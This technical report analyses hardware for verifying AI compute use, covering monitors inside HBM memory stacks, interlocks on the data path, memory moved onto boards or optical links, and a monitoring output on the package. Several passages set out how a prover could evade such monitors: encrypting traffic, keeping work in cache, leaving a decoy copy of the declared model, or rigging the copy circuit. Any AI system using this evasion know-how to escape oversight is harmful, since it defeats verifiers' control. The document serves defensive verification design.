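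Snapshots would be much faster than over PCIe. Each of an H100's five stacks holds 16 gigabytes and can transfer 670 gigabytes per second, so five monitors working at once could read the whole memory in 24 milliseconds. A device on PCIe needs at least 1.25 seconds. However, HBM has no way to make the processor wait, since data has to arrive a fixed number of clock cycles after each read command. To get a consistent snapshot, the monitors would probably need the prover's software to pause when asked. Pausing once a minute would take up 0.04% of the accelerator's time. The request would warn the prover, but the monitors could record any last-minute changes to the memory. Hashing data at 670 gigabytes per second would take a lot of circuitry, so each monitor might hash only a random part of its stack.

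The monitor could record instructions because the host loads each kernel's machine code into HBM, and the processor reads it from there. The monitor could hash the code as it is read and check the hash against a list of declared kernels. It would miss later runs in which the processor reads the same code from its cache. Petrie and Aarne note that instructions are good evidence only if the verifier trusts the accelerator to carry them out.

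Random checks would avoid that assumption. In a scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, the developer declares each operation and which blocks of memory hold its inputs and results. Suppose the declared operation multiplies matrix X by matrix W to give Y. The monitor picks one entry of Y at random, reads the row of X and the column of W that produced it, and repeats the calculation:

Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Xᵢₖ × Wₖⱼ

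If all the matrices are 8,192 by 8,192, computing one entry takes 8,192 multiplications, while the full product has about 67 million entries. If the accelerator did other work and filled Y with invented numbers, a single check would almost certainly expose it. A few wrong entries would probably go undetected, but they would not help a prover hide a large job.

Petrie and Aarne would like the monitor to keep up with one of the 192 processing units on a full Blackwell chip, Nvidia's successor to the H100. One unit provides about half a percent of the chip's computing power. They also warn that the accelerator may overwrite the inputs before the monitor has read them, so the timing needs care.

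As with the gateway for outside traffic, small rounding differences might cause an honest prover to fail a simple comparison. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a June 2026 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows that software can simulate a GPU's rounding and reproduce its results exactly. It is not clear whether a small chip under a memory stack could run such a simulation fast enough. If it can't, the chip could save the inputs and results for an auditor to check elsewhere.

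The monitor would then sign a statement with a private key that never leaves the monitor. The statement might record that all sampled calculations matched the declared ones during a given hour, and include hashes of the snapshots. The prover could give the signed statement to the verifier without revealing its model. The verifier would need to know that the corresponding public key belonged to a genuine monitor.

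The key and the records have to survive a power cut, but DRAM loses its contents without power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends permanent memory that only the security component can read or change. One suggestion is ordinary flash memory in a secure enclosure, with a filtered power supply to block attacks that disturb the voltage.

A full log might be too large to keep in the package. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator runs 10 kernels per second and that each takes 1 kilobyte to describe, or 864 megabytes a day. That rate looks far too low for some workloads. At 48 tokens per second, the 70-gigabyte model in the PCIe example could launch 1,000 kernels per token, which would produce about 4 terabytes of descriptions a day. The sequence of kernels repeats with every token, so the log should compress well, and the monitor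 could keep only a hash of the log while the prover stores the log itself.

### Four positions on the data path

Petrie and Aarne call a monitor an "interlock" if it sits on the data path, where it can inspect and block traffic. They consider four positions for an interlock: on the processor die, on a separate die beside the processor, in the HBM, or in the network.

| Position | What it could observe | Traffic on an H100 | Space | Whose cooperation it needs |
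|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor die | Memory, links and possibly the caches | Up to 3.35 terabytes per second from memory alone | Competes with computing circuits | Accelerator designer |
| Separate die beside the processor | Whichever links the designer routes through it | 128 gigabytes per second for PCIe, 900 for NVLink, more for memory | Takes room inside the package | Accelerator designer and packager |
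| HBM stack | Reads and writes to that stack | 670 gigabytes per second per stack | Tight limits on area, height and heat | Memory maker and packager, probably also the accelerator designer |
| Network card, relay or switch | Traffic that leaves the server or group | Up to 100 gigabytes per second for a fast network card | Much less restricted | Network equipment maker and data-centre operator |

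A monitor closest to the processor can observe the most but has the least time and space to work in. Extra delay matters most there because the processor uses its memory far more often than the network. A monitor that only copies signals the base die has already received need not delay them. Routing the signals through an additional die would add delay and use energy. A proposal at Hot Interconnects (2025), a conference on links between chips, would connect memory through a separate logic die. It gives the round-trip delay of a short link inside an advanced package as under 1 nanosecond, and the energy as 0.25 to 0.3 picojoules per bit. At an H100's full memory traffic, the link would use roughly 7 to 8 watts.

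An interlock in the network covers less of the work but can be used with an unmodified accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outsiders to adapt, particularly because it can also read HBM by DMA. They expect that changing any component that performance depends on, including the network card, the HBM and the processor, would need more industry cooperation than changing peripheral parts such as the server's management module. They leave open whether moving the monitor from the network card to the HBM would improve security significantly.

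As an interlock, a monitor inside the HBM stack also cannot control all incoming data, because data can reach the processor's caches over PCIe or NVLink without passing through a memory stack. Its advantage is that it can observe the work in progress, most of which never reaches the network.

### HBM4 and custom base dies

Until recently, memory makers mostly built base dies with the processes they use for DRAM. Those processes are good for making cells that hold a charge but poor for fast, compact logic, so a monitor that hashes data, signs statements and repeats calculations would have taken up a lot of space. The move to logic processes and custom base dies with HBM4 makes Petrie's idea more practical.

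*Enhancing Die-Stacked DRAM Resilience at Scale*, MIT CSAIL's notice for a talk by AMD engineer Sudhanva Gurumurthi, describes a new design for handling memory errors. Researchers developed the design, and JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, adopted it in the HBM3 standard. Memory makers then built it into products that the whole industry uses. A monitor could in principle follow the same route, but few customers have asked for one, whereas all of them want fewer memory errors.

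Companies are already planning to put other functions in the base die. Marvell's *How do you get more data to the processor faster?* announces a collaboration on custom HBM with Samsung, Micron and SK hynix, the three main HBM makers, partly to fit more memory into each accelerator. In Marvell's *Custom HBM Compute Architecture*, SK hynix vice president Sunny Kang says the collaboration will help the company tailor products to customers' workloads and infrastructure. These are marketing statements and do not show that a finished product exists.

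Researchers have gone further and proposed computing inside the stack. Semiconductor Engineering's *How Will The Custom HBM Business Work?* lists an SK hynix paper on circuits in custom HBM that convert compactly stored weights into a form ready for calculation. Semiconductor Engineering also describes a design by researchers from several universities, Nvidia and Samsung. It replaces the GPU's computing dies with HBM stacks that do some of the processing. If a stack can run part of a language model, it could surely hold a monitor, though the monitor and the computing circuits would compete for space.

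| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Accelerators in use | Stacks with conventional base dies |
| Test silicon | An HBM4 interface chip running with real memory at 9.2 gigabits per second per line |
| Announced products | Marvell's custom HBM; Qualcomm's AI250 and AI300 |
| Research designs | Weight conversion and other processing inside HBM |
| Proposal for verification | Guaranteeable Memory |

Synopsys reported the HBM4 test result in February 2026. Peddie's *Qualcomm pushes compute next to memory* explains that the Qualcomm products stack DRAM directly on a logic die instead of using standard HBM. None of these companies has announced a monitor for verification.

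An open-source chip that works with HBM is at least realistic. PULP Platform (2026), a university project for open chip designs, built Occamy, a processor with two dies and 32 gibibytes of HBM2E on a silicon interposer. But Occamy's dies are on the processor's side of the memory bus, so its designers did not have to fit anything underneath a stack or persuade a memory maker to change its product.

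Customisation could also undermine one of Petrie's main arguments, that a single chiplet design can serve many accelerators, because this holds only if their stacks work alike. If Nvidia, Google and others each order a different base die, the monitor may need a new version for each. In slides for a Stanford panel, Hoshik Kim of SK hynix lists "Custom Memory vs. Standard Memory" among the underappreciated challenges for new memory, along with a chicken-and-egg problem. A monitor would face the second problem too, because memory makers are unlikely to build one without orders and governments may hesitate to require one that nobody makes.

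### Exporting one part in a thousand

A monitor inside the stack would not have to send out everything it records. Suppose it exports a thousandth of an H100's peak memory traffic:

26.8 terabits per second ÷ 1,000 = 26.8 gigabits per second

The sample would total about 27 gigabits (3.35 gigabytes) per second, with each of the five stacks supplying a fifth. A full copy needs 34 optical links of 800 gigabits per second, but the sample would use about 3% of one. It would also fit on one of the 16 lanes of the H100's PCIe connection. The monitors could send the sample through the processor if they signed and numbered each piece. The processor could still delay or drop pieces, but the recipient could detect any that were changed or missing.

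How the monitor chooses its sample greatly affects what an auditor can do with it. Ahn points out in *A RoMe paper accepted at HPCA 2026 (along with three other papers)* that HBM still moves data in 32-byte pieces, while language models use continuous blocks of kilobytes to megabytes. If the monitor kept one piece in a thousand at random, it would save about 33 scattered pieces of a one-megabyte block. An auditor could compare these with the declared weights but could not use them to repeat a calculation.

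The monitors could instead record everything for one random microsecond in each millisecond. Each stack would produce up to 670 kilobytes in that time, which could fit in a small buffer on the chip. Together the five stacks would capture up to 3.35 megabytes, enough for about 400 complete columns of an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix of 8-bit weights if the columns are stored one after another.

An accelerator constantly running the 70-gigabyte model at full memory bandwidth reads it about 48 times a second. If each recording lands on a random part of the model, the recordings would cover 99% of the weights after about 96 seconds. An auditor who could compare the recorded weights with the declared ones would almost immediately catch a prover who ran a different model most of the time. The recordings would also reveal a 20-millisecond optimizer update, because about 20 of them would fall within it and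 show writes to the weights. Power recordings of a few seconds can miss such updates.

The recordings could still miss short events. Reading one megabyte at full speed takes about 0.3 microseconds, so a single read has about a 0.13% chance of overlapping a recording. A prover could use an occasional small transfer to load a secret instruction or retrieve a short result. The auditor might also record a suspicious calculation without learning where its inputs came from or what happened to its output.

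Counters would fill some of these gaps because they can cover all the traffic without exporting any of its contents. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which the prover declares which memory locations will hold the weights, training data and usage data. With such a map, a monitor could count every write to the region for weights, which should receive none during inference after the model has loaded. A prover could still train a small set of added weights in a region declared for something else, so the verifier would also need samples from the other regions.

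### Traffic the monitor could miss

An accelerator usually spreads each large block of data across all its stacks so it can read from them at the same time. A monitor under one H100 stack would have only about a fifth of a matrix. To repeat a calculation, it would need the pieces held by the other four. HBM stacks have no direct connection to each other, so the monitors would have to exchange data through the processor, with signatures to prevent tampering. This would add traffic and complexity to what Petrie presents as a small chip.

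Large models raise the same problem between accelerators. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing logs of data in memory to confirm that one accelerator received what another reportedly sent. This would work only if both accelerators had monitors, because a prover could otherwise attribute invented data to the unmonitored one.

Data that stays on the processor die would never reach the monitor. An H100's 50-megabyte cache can hold the activations passing between a model's layers, and software often combines several operations to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. The monitor would then have to repeat every operation between the last input it recorded and the next output. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that hidden state inside the accelerator would make these checks difficult.

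The cache's small size limits what a prover can hide there. At 16 bytes per weight, 50 megabytes is enough to train a model with about 3 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a modern language model. But some accelerators have much more memory on the processor. d-Matrix (2025), a chip start-up, lists 2 gigabytes of SRAM for its Corsair accelerator, with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second. Corsair's larger external LPDDR5 memory provides only 0.4 terabytes per second. A monitor on the external memory could miss nearly all the work of a small model on such a chip.

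The processor could also encrypt what it writes. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost on an H100, mainly to show how a guarantee processor might protect data. They assume about 75 operations per byte and an H100 that can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second:

3 × 10¹² bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 11%

Encrypting all HBM traffic would therefore use about 11% of the chip's computing power. They note that modified GPU kernels might be able to do this without new hardware, if the keys could be transported safely. A prover could use the same encryption to hide its work from the monitor, and might accept the 11% loss to do so. Manufacturers could reduce that loss. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms* recommends that every die in a package be able to set up a secure session with the others. If the processor and DRAM shared a key that the monitor did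 not have, the monitor would record only ciphertext.

A verifier could respond by requiring the prover to keep declared data unencrypted. Encrypted weights would then fail to match the declared model, revealing the attempt to hide them. The prover might instead leave an unencrypted copy of the declared model in memory while working on an encrypted model stored elsewhere. A device that only requests memory contents over PCIe would miss this, but a monitor in the stack could detect that the processor hardly ever read the unencrypted copy. To avoid detection, the prover would have to read that copy regularly, which would slow its hidden job.

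Data could also leave the HBM for the host's memory or a disk. A memory wipe might deal with that, but it takes much longer in practice than PCIe's peak speed suggests. Based on early experiments on clusters of Nvidia H200s, samdorey's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping one compute tray of newer GB200 accelerators would take about 43 minutes, excluding its disks. Including the disks would raise that to about 24 hours because they are slow to write. A monitor in the stack could confirm that the HBM had been wiped, but not that the host's memory or disks had been.

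### Heat and height

DRAM leaks charge faster as it gets hotter, and a monitor at the bottom of the stack would be far from the cooling plate. According to ServeTheHome, d-Matrix says it can keep DRAM below 100°C in a liquid-cooled design with one layer of memory if the logic on top produces no more than 0.5 watts per square millimetre. HBM is harder to cool because heat from the base die has to pass through as many as 16 DRAM dies.

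A B200 accelerator uses up to 1,200 watts. If a monitor used the same power as one of the 192 processing units on a full Blackwell chip, it would add about 6 watts. That seems manageable if the circuits are spread across the 110 square millimetres of a typical stack. If they were concentrated in 10 square millimetres, they would reach 0.6 watts per square millimetre, which is more than d-Matrix allows even in its easier design. A B200 has eight stacks, so giving each one a monitor would add 50 watts, or about 4%. The designer could divide the checking among the stacks and use much less power.

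Petrie and Aarne think companies might accept a cost increase of 1% or 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. A monitor that only counts and hashes a small sample should fit within these limits more easily than one that repeats calculations.

### Trusting the memory maker

Petrie's design removes the need to trust the processor, but someone still has to make the monitor and put it in the package. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets* warns that someone could replace a chiplet with a malicious one at any point in the supply chain, and that the replacement might appear to work normally. Samsung and SK hynix are South Korean and Micron is American, so a Chinese verifier might have little confidence in a monitor made by any of them.

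The prover would worry that a chip under the memory could copy model weights or quietly alter them. Even a die that is not on the data's direct route can be used to gather a lot of information. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) describes a malicious chiplet that identifies which addresses other chiplets write to by monitoring the messages that keep their caches consistent. Petrie and Aarne also consider sabotage, in which a state hides a flaw that introduces occasional errors into a rival's AI development.

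Petrie and Aarne's main answer is for the designers to publish the monitor's plans and for inspectors to compare them with scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting a result when at least two agree. This defends well against a single dishonest supplier, but it would be hard to fit three processors under every HBM stack. Scanning a monitor closely would also mean taking apart a package worth tens of thousands of dollars, and the scan could still miss a flaw like the altered doping that Cankaya cites.

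Placing the monitor inside the HBM stack does help against tampering after the accelerator leaves the factory. Petrie and Aarne expect an attacker to need advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam, to modify a monitor on the chip itself. Doing this to thousands of accelerators without damaging them would be very difficult. A prover would probably find it easier to acquire accelerators that never had a monitor, and a signed statement from one accelerator does not show that another exists. Baker and colleagues therefore treat searching for undeclared computing and checking what the prover has declared as separate tasks.

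### How long replacement would take

Nobody can add this monitor to existing HBM, so a verifier would have to wait for new accelerators to replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate the wait for monitors integrated into accelerator hardware in general. Adding the changes to all leading designs might take 1 to 4 years. Based on work by the research institute Epoch AI, they then allow 2.7 to 3.9 years for a new generation to make the previous one obsolete for frontier AI development:

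1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

The estimated period begins when manufacturers start work, not when a government or researcher proposes the idea. If they started in January 2027, they would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne call the design period a rough estimate because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. Their range is not specific to HBM, and an HBM redesign could take longer because a memory maker, a packager and an accelerator designer would have to coordinate.

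The replacement period also depends on continued rapid growth. Petrie and Aarne cite growth of about 2.3 times a year in the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips. At that rate, if every new accelerator had a monitor, the old ones would make up about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. With growth of only 1.5 times a year, reaching 11% would take about five and a half years. Even 4% of the world's AI computing power could support a large secret project.

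Other estimates are a little shorter. Scher and Thiergart estimate 2 to 5 years for a related mechanism that lets chips run only workloads a verifier has approved. Petrie and Aarne think a version retrofitted to existing accelerators could be ready in 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward. They estimate designing the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, which a modest team could complete well before the old accelerators were gone.

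## Redesign: bringing memory traffic out of the package

A verifier that relies on a monitor inside the HBM stack has to trust the companies that build it. If memory traffic left the package on wires or optical fibres, the verifier could attach its own device instead. Four hardware changes might seem to allow this: putting the memory on the circuit board, moving HBM onto an ordinary package substrate, connecting the processor to memory outside the package with optical links, and adding a monitoring output to the package.

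Engineers developed the first three to save money or add memory. Nobody seems to have proposed them for verification, and using them that way is an extrapolation from ordinary memory engineering. The monitoring output is closer to published verification proposals, though Petrie's proposed monitor would check the traffic inside the package and send out only signed results.

### Memory on the circuit board

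The most direct change would be to replace HBM with plug-in DDR5. At 4,800 million transfers per second, the slowest common speed for server modules, one module carries 38.4 gigabytes per second. To match an H100:

3,350 ÷ 38.4 = 87.2

The accelerator would need about 87 modules, each with its own bus, because two modules on one bus share its bandwidth.

The 87 buses would have 5,568 data lines, only slightly more than the 5,120 in an H100's HBM. But every line would have to leave the package through its own contact, and these contacts are about a millimetre apart. A server module needs roughly 140 signal connections, including those for error correction, timing and commands, so 87 modules would need about 12,000. Those contacts would fill a square 11 centimetres on each side, not counting any for power. By comparison, AMD's SP5 socket for server processors has 6,096 contacts in total and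 supports 12 memory channels.

The circuit board would also have to be very large. If each slot is 14 centimetres long and the slots are 0.8 centimetres apart, 87 of them cover about 970 square centimetres, more than one and a half sheets of A4 paper. For eight accelerators, the memory slots alone would need over twice the floor area of a typical rack server.

If each module drew 5 watts, the 87 modules would use 435 watts, compared with the rough estimate of 107 watts for an H100's HBM at full speed. The longer wires would add only a few nanoseconds of delay.

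A designer could accept less bandwidth. With 12 modules, an accelerator would have 461 gigabytes per second, about a seventh of the H100's bandwidth. One pass through the 70-gigabyte model would take 152 milliseconds instead of 21, so a single user would get fewer than 7 tokens per second instead of 48.

Soldered graphics memory is a more realistic replacement. A GDDR7 chip with 32 data lines at 28 gigabits per second carries 112 gigabytes per second, so 30 chips would match an H100's memory bandwidth. At 3 gigabytes each, they would also hold slightly more data. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card already has 16 GDDR7 chips. However, each line runs nearly six times as fast as in the DDR5 design, which makes it much harder to tap.

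With either type of memory, taps could capture all the traffic between the processor and its memory, but the verifier would need one on every module or chip, as on a DDR5 server. Socketed memory would also give the prover more room to hide data. With 64-gigabyte modules, the DDR5 design would hold 5.6 terabytes, 70 times as much as an H100. Filling it with random data over PCIe for a memory wipe would take at least 87 seconds, compared with 1.25 seconds for an H100.

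### SPHBM4

JEDEC has published the SPHBM4 standard, which lets manufacturers mount HBM on an ordinary organic substrate. An SPHBM4 stack contains the same DRAM dies as HBM4 but has a different base die. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* explains that the new base die combines the memory's internal channels in groups of four. Each group has 256 data lines inside the stack and 64 outside, and the outside lines run four times as fast.

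The stack has a quarter as many outside lines as HBM4, which leaves more room for each contact. The standard calls for contacts more than 90 micrometres apart, compared with about 55 in HBM2E. That gives each contact at least 2.7 times the area, enough for the coarser wiring of an organic substrate. The wires can be up to 20 millimetres long, so the stacks no longer have to sit against the processor. According to Electronic Design, three stacks could fit along a 25-millimetre processor edge that has room for only two HBM4 stacks.

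The accelerator would lose little from the change. The standard allows speeds of 22.4 to 46 gigabits per second on each line, or 1.4 to 2.9 terabytes per second for a stack, compared with about 2 terabytes per second for an HBM4 stack. According to Tom's Hardware, the extra processing can add a few nanoseconds of delay, and it is too early to tell which design uses less power.

A verifier would gain almost nothing, because the bus would still be inside the package. A manufacturer also could not easily put the stack in a separate package, because the signals would have to cross the processor's substrate, the circuit board and a second substrate. That route would probably exceed 20 millimetres.

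If a manufacturer added branches from the memory lines down to spare solder balls, a branch long enough to reach a tap on the board would reflect a delayed copy of each bit into the bits behind it. At 32 gigabits per second, a bit lasts 31 picoseconds, and the signal travels less than 5 millimetres in that time. The manufacturer would instead need a circuit inside the package to receive and retransmit the signal, which is the same as building a monitoring output.

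Nvidia's NVHBM design, which StorageReview says uses 15% less power than standard HBM4E, goes in the opposite direction by moving the memory controller into the memory stack. The processor would no longer need to send standard DRAM commands across the package. Even if a future tap reached those wires, it might have to decode a proprietary Nvidia format.

### Optical links to memory

Light fades very little over a few metres of fibre, so memory can move out of the package without long copper wires. In *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators*, Ding and Diep (2025) propose replacing one of an accelerator's HBM stacks with an optical chiplet. Fibres would connect the chiplet to a separate module with its own HBM and up to 2 terabytes of DDR5. Both worked at Celestial AI, a start-up whose technology Marvell now offers.

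#### Shared memory for saved conversations

Marvell's first version leaves the accelerator's HBM in place. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (Ding, Nishant and colleagues, 2026) describes a box with 32 terabytes of DDR5 that up to 16 servers can share. A card in each server converts memory requests to light. Each server's PCIe connection limits it to 128 gigabytes per second in each direction, about 1/26 of a single H100's memory bandwidth. In an emulation of the hardware, a read from an otherwise idle system took 283 nanoseconds.

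The box is meant for the KV cache, the intermediate results that a language model saves for each token of a conversation so it doesn't have to recompute them. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, Ding and colleagues calculate about 328 kilobytes per token, or 3.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens.

A tap on the fibres would capture these conversations as they moved in and out, but would miss the weights that the accelerator keeps reading from HBM. The KV cache is still good evidence, because its contents depend on both the model and the text. An auditor could re-run a sampled conversation with the declared model and compare the resulting KV cache with the captured one.

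The box has a separate optical path between each server port and each of its 16 memory modules. A server's requests are spread across all 16 modules, so a tap on one path would capture only about a sixteenth of that server's traffic.

#### Moving the HBM itself

A monitor would learn more if the accelerator's main memory were at the other end of the fibre. Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optically Connected Multi-Stack HBM Modules for Large Language Model Training and Inference*, designed such a system around a processor the size of Nvidia's A100. They replaced its six HBM stacks with six pairs of optical chiplets and put the HBM in separate packages. Each pair has 16 channels, and each channel has one fibre for outgoing data, one for incoming data and one that supplies plain laser light. A data fibre carries 64 wavelengths at 16 gigabits per second each, or about 1 terabit per second:

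6 × 16 × 1 terabit per second = 96 terabits (12 terabytes) per second

That is the bandwidth in each direction, over three times the H100's total. The design also has room for 576 gigabytes of memory. Ou and colleagues simulated the design's performance but did not build it.

All the traffic between the processor and its memory would cross 192 data fibres outside the package. A verifier could put a splitter on each one and use an optical switch to record from one fibre at random, as Cankaya proposes for network links. The monitor would have to separate the 64 wavelengths and handle a terabit per second. The verifier would also need to know how the designers had divided addresses among the fibres.

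Hardware for such a link is becoming available. Converge Digest reports that a newer Celestial chiplet carries 16 terabits per second in each direction and supports direct HBM transactions. Two of these chiplets could carry an H100's peak memory traffic.

Optical memory links can also stay inside the package. *Panel-Scale Reconfigurable Photonic Interconnects for Scalable AI Computation* (2025) describes an interposer that uses light to carry all of a processor's data, 26.6 terabits per second. Some of that data travels between the processor and twelve HBM stacks on the same interposer, so it would never reach an outside fibre.

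#### Energy and delay

Converting signals to light and back uses more energy than sending them a few millimetres through silicon. The next table applies four published figures to an H100's peak memory traffic of 26.8 terabits per second. The figures exclude the energy that the DRAM uses.

| Link | Picojoules per bit | Power at the H100's peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| HBM interface circuits | 0.29 | 8 watts |
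| Target in a research roadmap | Under 1 | Under 27 watts |
| Celestial's claim | About 2.4 | 64 watts |
| Ding and Diep's assumption for an optical transceiver | 5 | 134 watts |

Converge Digest reports Celestial's claim. The target, a goal for future hardware rather than a measurement, comes from a paper by SK hynix and several universities. StorageReview summarises the paper in *SK hynix Takes Its Co-Packaged Optics Roadmap to Nature Electronics*.

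Each metre of fibre adds about 5 nanoseconds in each direction. An accelerator can hide some delay by requesting data earlier, but it must then keep track of more unfinished requests. With 10 metres of fibre, the round trip adds 100 nanoseconds:

3.35 terabytes per second × 100 nanoseconds = 335 kilobytes

To keep its full bandwidth, an H100 would need another 335 kilobytes of data in transit at any moment, equivalent to more than 10,000 reads of 32 bytes each. Its designers would have to add circuits to manage these extra reads. A one-metre link would need only a tenth as many.

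#### Would a splitter fit?

The working link could probably accommodate a splitter if the manufacturer planned for it. A 90/10 splitter weakens the signal by up to 0.8 decibels, including imperfections, which a laser about 20% more powerful would make up. Adding one to a finished product would be riskier, because a designer trying to save energy has little reason to provide more light than the link needs.

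The monitor's share of the light is a bigger problem. It receives a ninth as much as the memory does:

10 × log₁₀(9) = 9.5 dB less

The monitor could use the same kind of receiver only if the link normally delivered at least nine times as much light as it needed. Otherwise, it would need a more sensitive receiver or an amplifier that works across all the wavelengths. The low data rate per wavelength in Ou and colleagues' design would help, since a receiver generally needs less light at 16 gigabits per second than at the 200 gigabits per second of the fastest network lanes.

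The manufacturer could instead divide the light equally and double the laser power. If the lasers used 1 of Celestial's 2.4 picojoules per bit, this would add about 27 watts at the H100's peak rate. That is about 4% of an H100's power, which a prover under a treaty might accept. A test would need to show that both receivers could read the signal reliably.

### A monitoring output on the package

Many processors have a trace port, a debugging output that sends out a compressed log of the instructions the processor runs. A manufacturer could add a similar output for memory. A circuit beside the memory controllers would copy selected transactions to a few extra contacts on the package, and the verifier would connect its own recorder to those contacts.

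The output could be surprisingly small. At full speed, an H100 makes about 105 billion 32-byte reads per second, and a 5-byte address for each would add up to over 500 gigabytes per second. But language models mostly read long continuous blocks, so the circuit could combine the reads in each block into one 16-byte record of the starting address, length, time and type of access. For blocks of one megabyte:

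3.35 million blocks per second × 16 bytes = 54 megabytes per second

An ordinary gigabit network cable could carry this. The circuit could add short samples of the contents, as a monitor in the HBM stack would. It would not slow the accelerator if it copied transactions without delaying them, and it should use little extra power. A prover could make the log larger by scattering its reads, but that would slow its own work and look suspicious.

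The verifier receives only what the circuit copies. Suppose the prover runs the declared 70-gigabyte model half the time and a forbidden one the other half. A rigged circuit could leave out every transaction in the memory region that holds the forbidden model. The recorder would then get a consistent log of the declared work, and the contents of every sample would match the declared weights.

The verifier could choose the samples by sending the circuit random numbers, but the circuit could still substitute data from the declared model. Comparing the log with the current on the memory rail would be more useful. If the log showed half of the H100's peak traffic while the HBM drew enough power for all of it, the log would be incomplete. The comparison would expose a large omission but probably not a small one, because the energy per bit varies.

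A simpler circuit would be easier to trust because inspectors would have much less to check. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving a monitor direct access to a simple part of the data path, such as a buffer, while the accelerator's designers remain responsible for the rest. The circuit could copy everything in that buffer whenever an outside timing signal triggered it, with no ability to skip particular addresses. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the finished chip matched the design and that no memory traffic bypassed the buffer.

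This is not enough if the verifier trusts no chip that the prover's side made, which is the case Cankaya designs for. With DDR5 or optical memory, the verifier's own device would receive the original signals, so no circuit in the accelerator could leave data out of the copy.

### The four designs compared

| | DDR5 on the board | SPHBM4 | Optical link to outside HBM | Monitoring output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
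| Where a tap would go | Between each module and its slot | No position outside the package | On the fibres | On the output's contacts |
| What it would capture | All traffic to the tapped modules | Nothing | All traffic on the tapped fibres | Only what the circuit copies |
| Bandwidth | About 87 modules to match an H100 | 1.4 to 2.9 terabytes per second per stack | 12 terabytes per second each way, in simulation | Unchanged |
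| Power | Roughly 435 watts for 87 modules | Not yet known | About 27 to 134 watts for an H100's traffic, plus the DRAM | Probably small |
| Added delay | A few nanoseconds | A few nanoseconds | 10 nanoseconds per metre for a round trip, plus conversion | None, if it only copies |
| Original purpose | Server memory | Cheaper packaging | More memory per accelerator | Debugging |
| Proposed for verification | No | No | No | Not in this form, but related to Petrie and Aarne's proposals |

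An optical link to HBM outside the package looks like the best of these options for a verifier who wants the original signals at full bandwidth, but it is also the furthest from an existing product. A monitoring output would be much easier to build and might be enough if the parties trust the same chipmaker.

### Exposure and confidentiality

A memory bus that a verifier can tap is also easier for a thief to tap. Nvidia can leave the H100's HBM unencrypted because an attacker would have to open the package to read it. If the same traffic crossed a circuit board or a fibre, anyone who reached the link could copy the model's weights and its users' conversations. Companies would probably refuse to buy such an accelerator unless it encrypted this traffic.

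Encryption does not have to slow memory much. For links between accelerators, Petrie and Aarne discuss AES-GCM, which combines the data with a stream of random-looking bits. The hardware can compute this stream before the data arrives, so encrypting adds almost no delay. But it must never reuse a starting number with the same key, because an attacker could exploit the repetition.

For memory, the processor would therefore need a new number for each write, which it would store for later reads along with a code that reveals tampering. If the number and code together took up 24 bytes, they would add 75% to the size of a 32-byte piece of data, but only about 2% to a one-kilobyte block. AI accelerators could use large blocks for their weights, but small scattered writes would then take more work.

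What the monitor could still learn would depend on how much the manufacturer encrypted:

| What the accelerator encrypts | What the monitor could learn | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Contents, addresses and timing | The same, including the weights |
| Data only | Addresses and timing | Clues to the model's design |
| Data and addresses | Timing and volume | Much less |

The prover could give the monitor the key so that it could check encrypted contents, but this would make the monitor a valuable target for theft. It would be safer for the monitor to store random samples of the encrypted traffic on site. When the verifier challenged a sample, the prover would decrypt it inside a secured facility and show that it matched the declared work. The prover could not fake a match, because no false key would turn a megabyte of recorded traffic into the declared weights.

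This only works if the prover can obtain the key, which confidential computing is meant to prevent. An accelerator that gave its operator the memory key would support verification but no longer protect customers from the operator. To keep that protection, customers would have to hold the key instead and take part in the checks.

A manufacturer could also leave the bus unencrypted and put it inside a secure enclosure. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures ranging from a single chip to a whole rack. Putting the accelerator, its outside memory and the monitor in one enclosure would keep the exposed wires or fibres out of an ordinary thief's reach. A larger enclosure would be quicker to design, but it would contain more parts that could fail, and for security nobody should open it for repairs. Petrie and Aarne also think a state could probably break into the best enclosures available today. The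 prover would then risk a rival state stealing its model, and the verifier would risk the prover tampering with the monitor.
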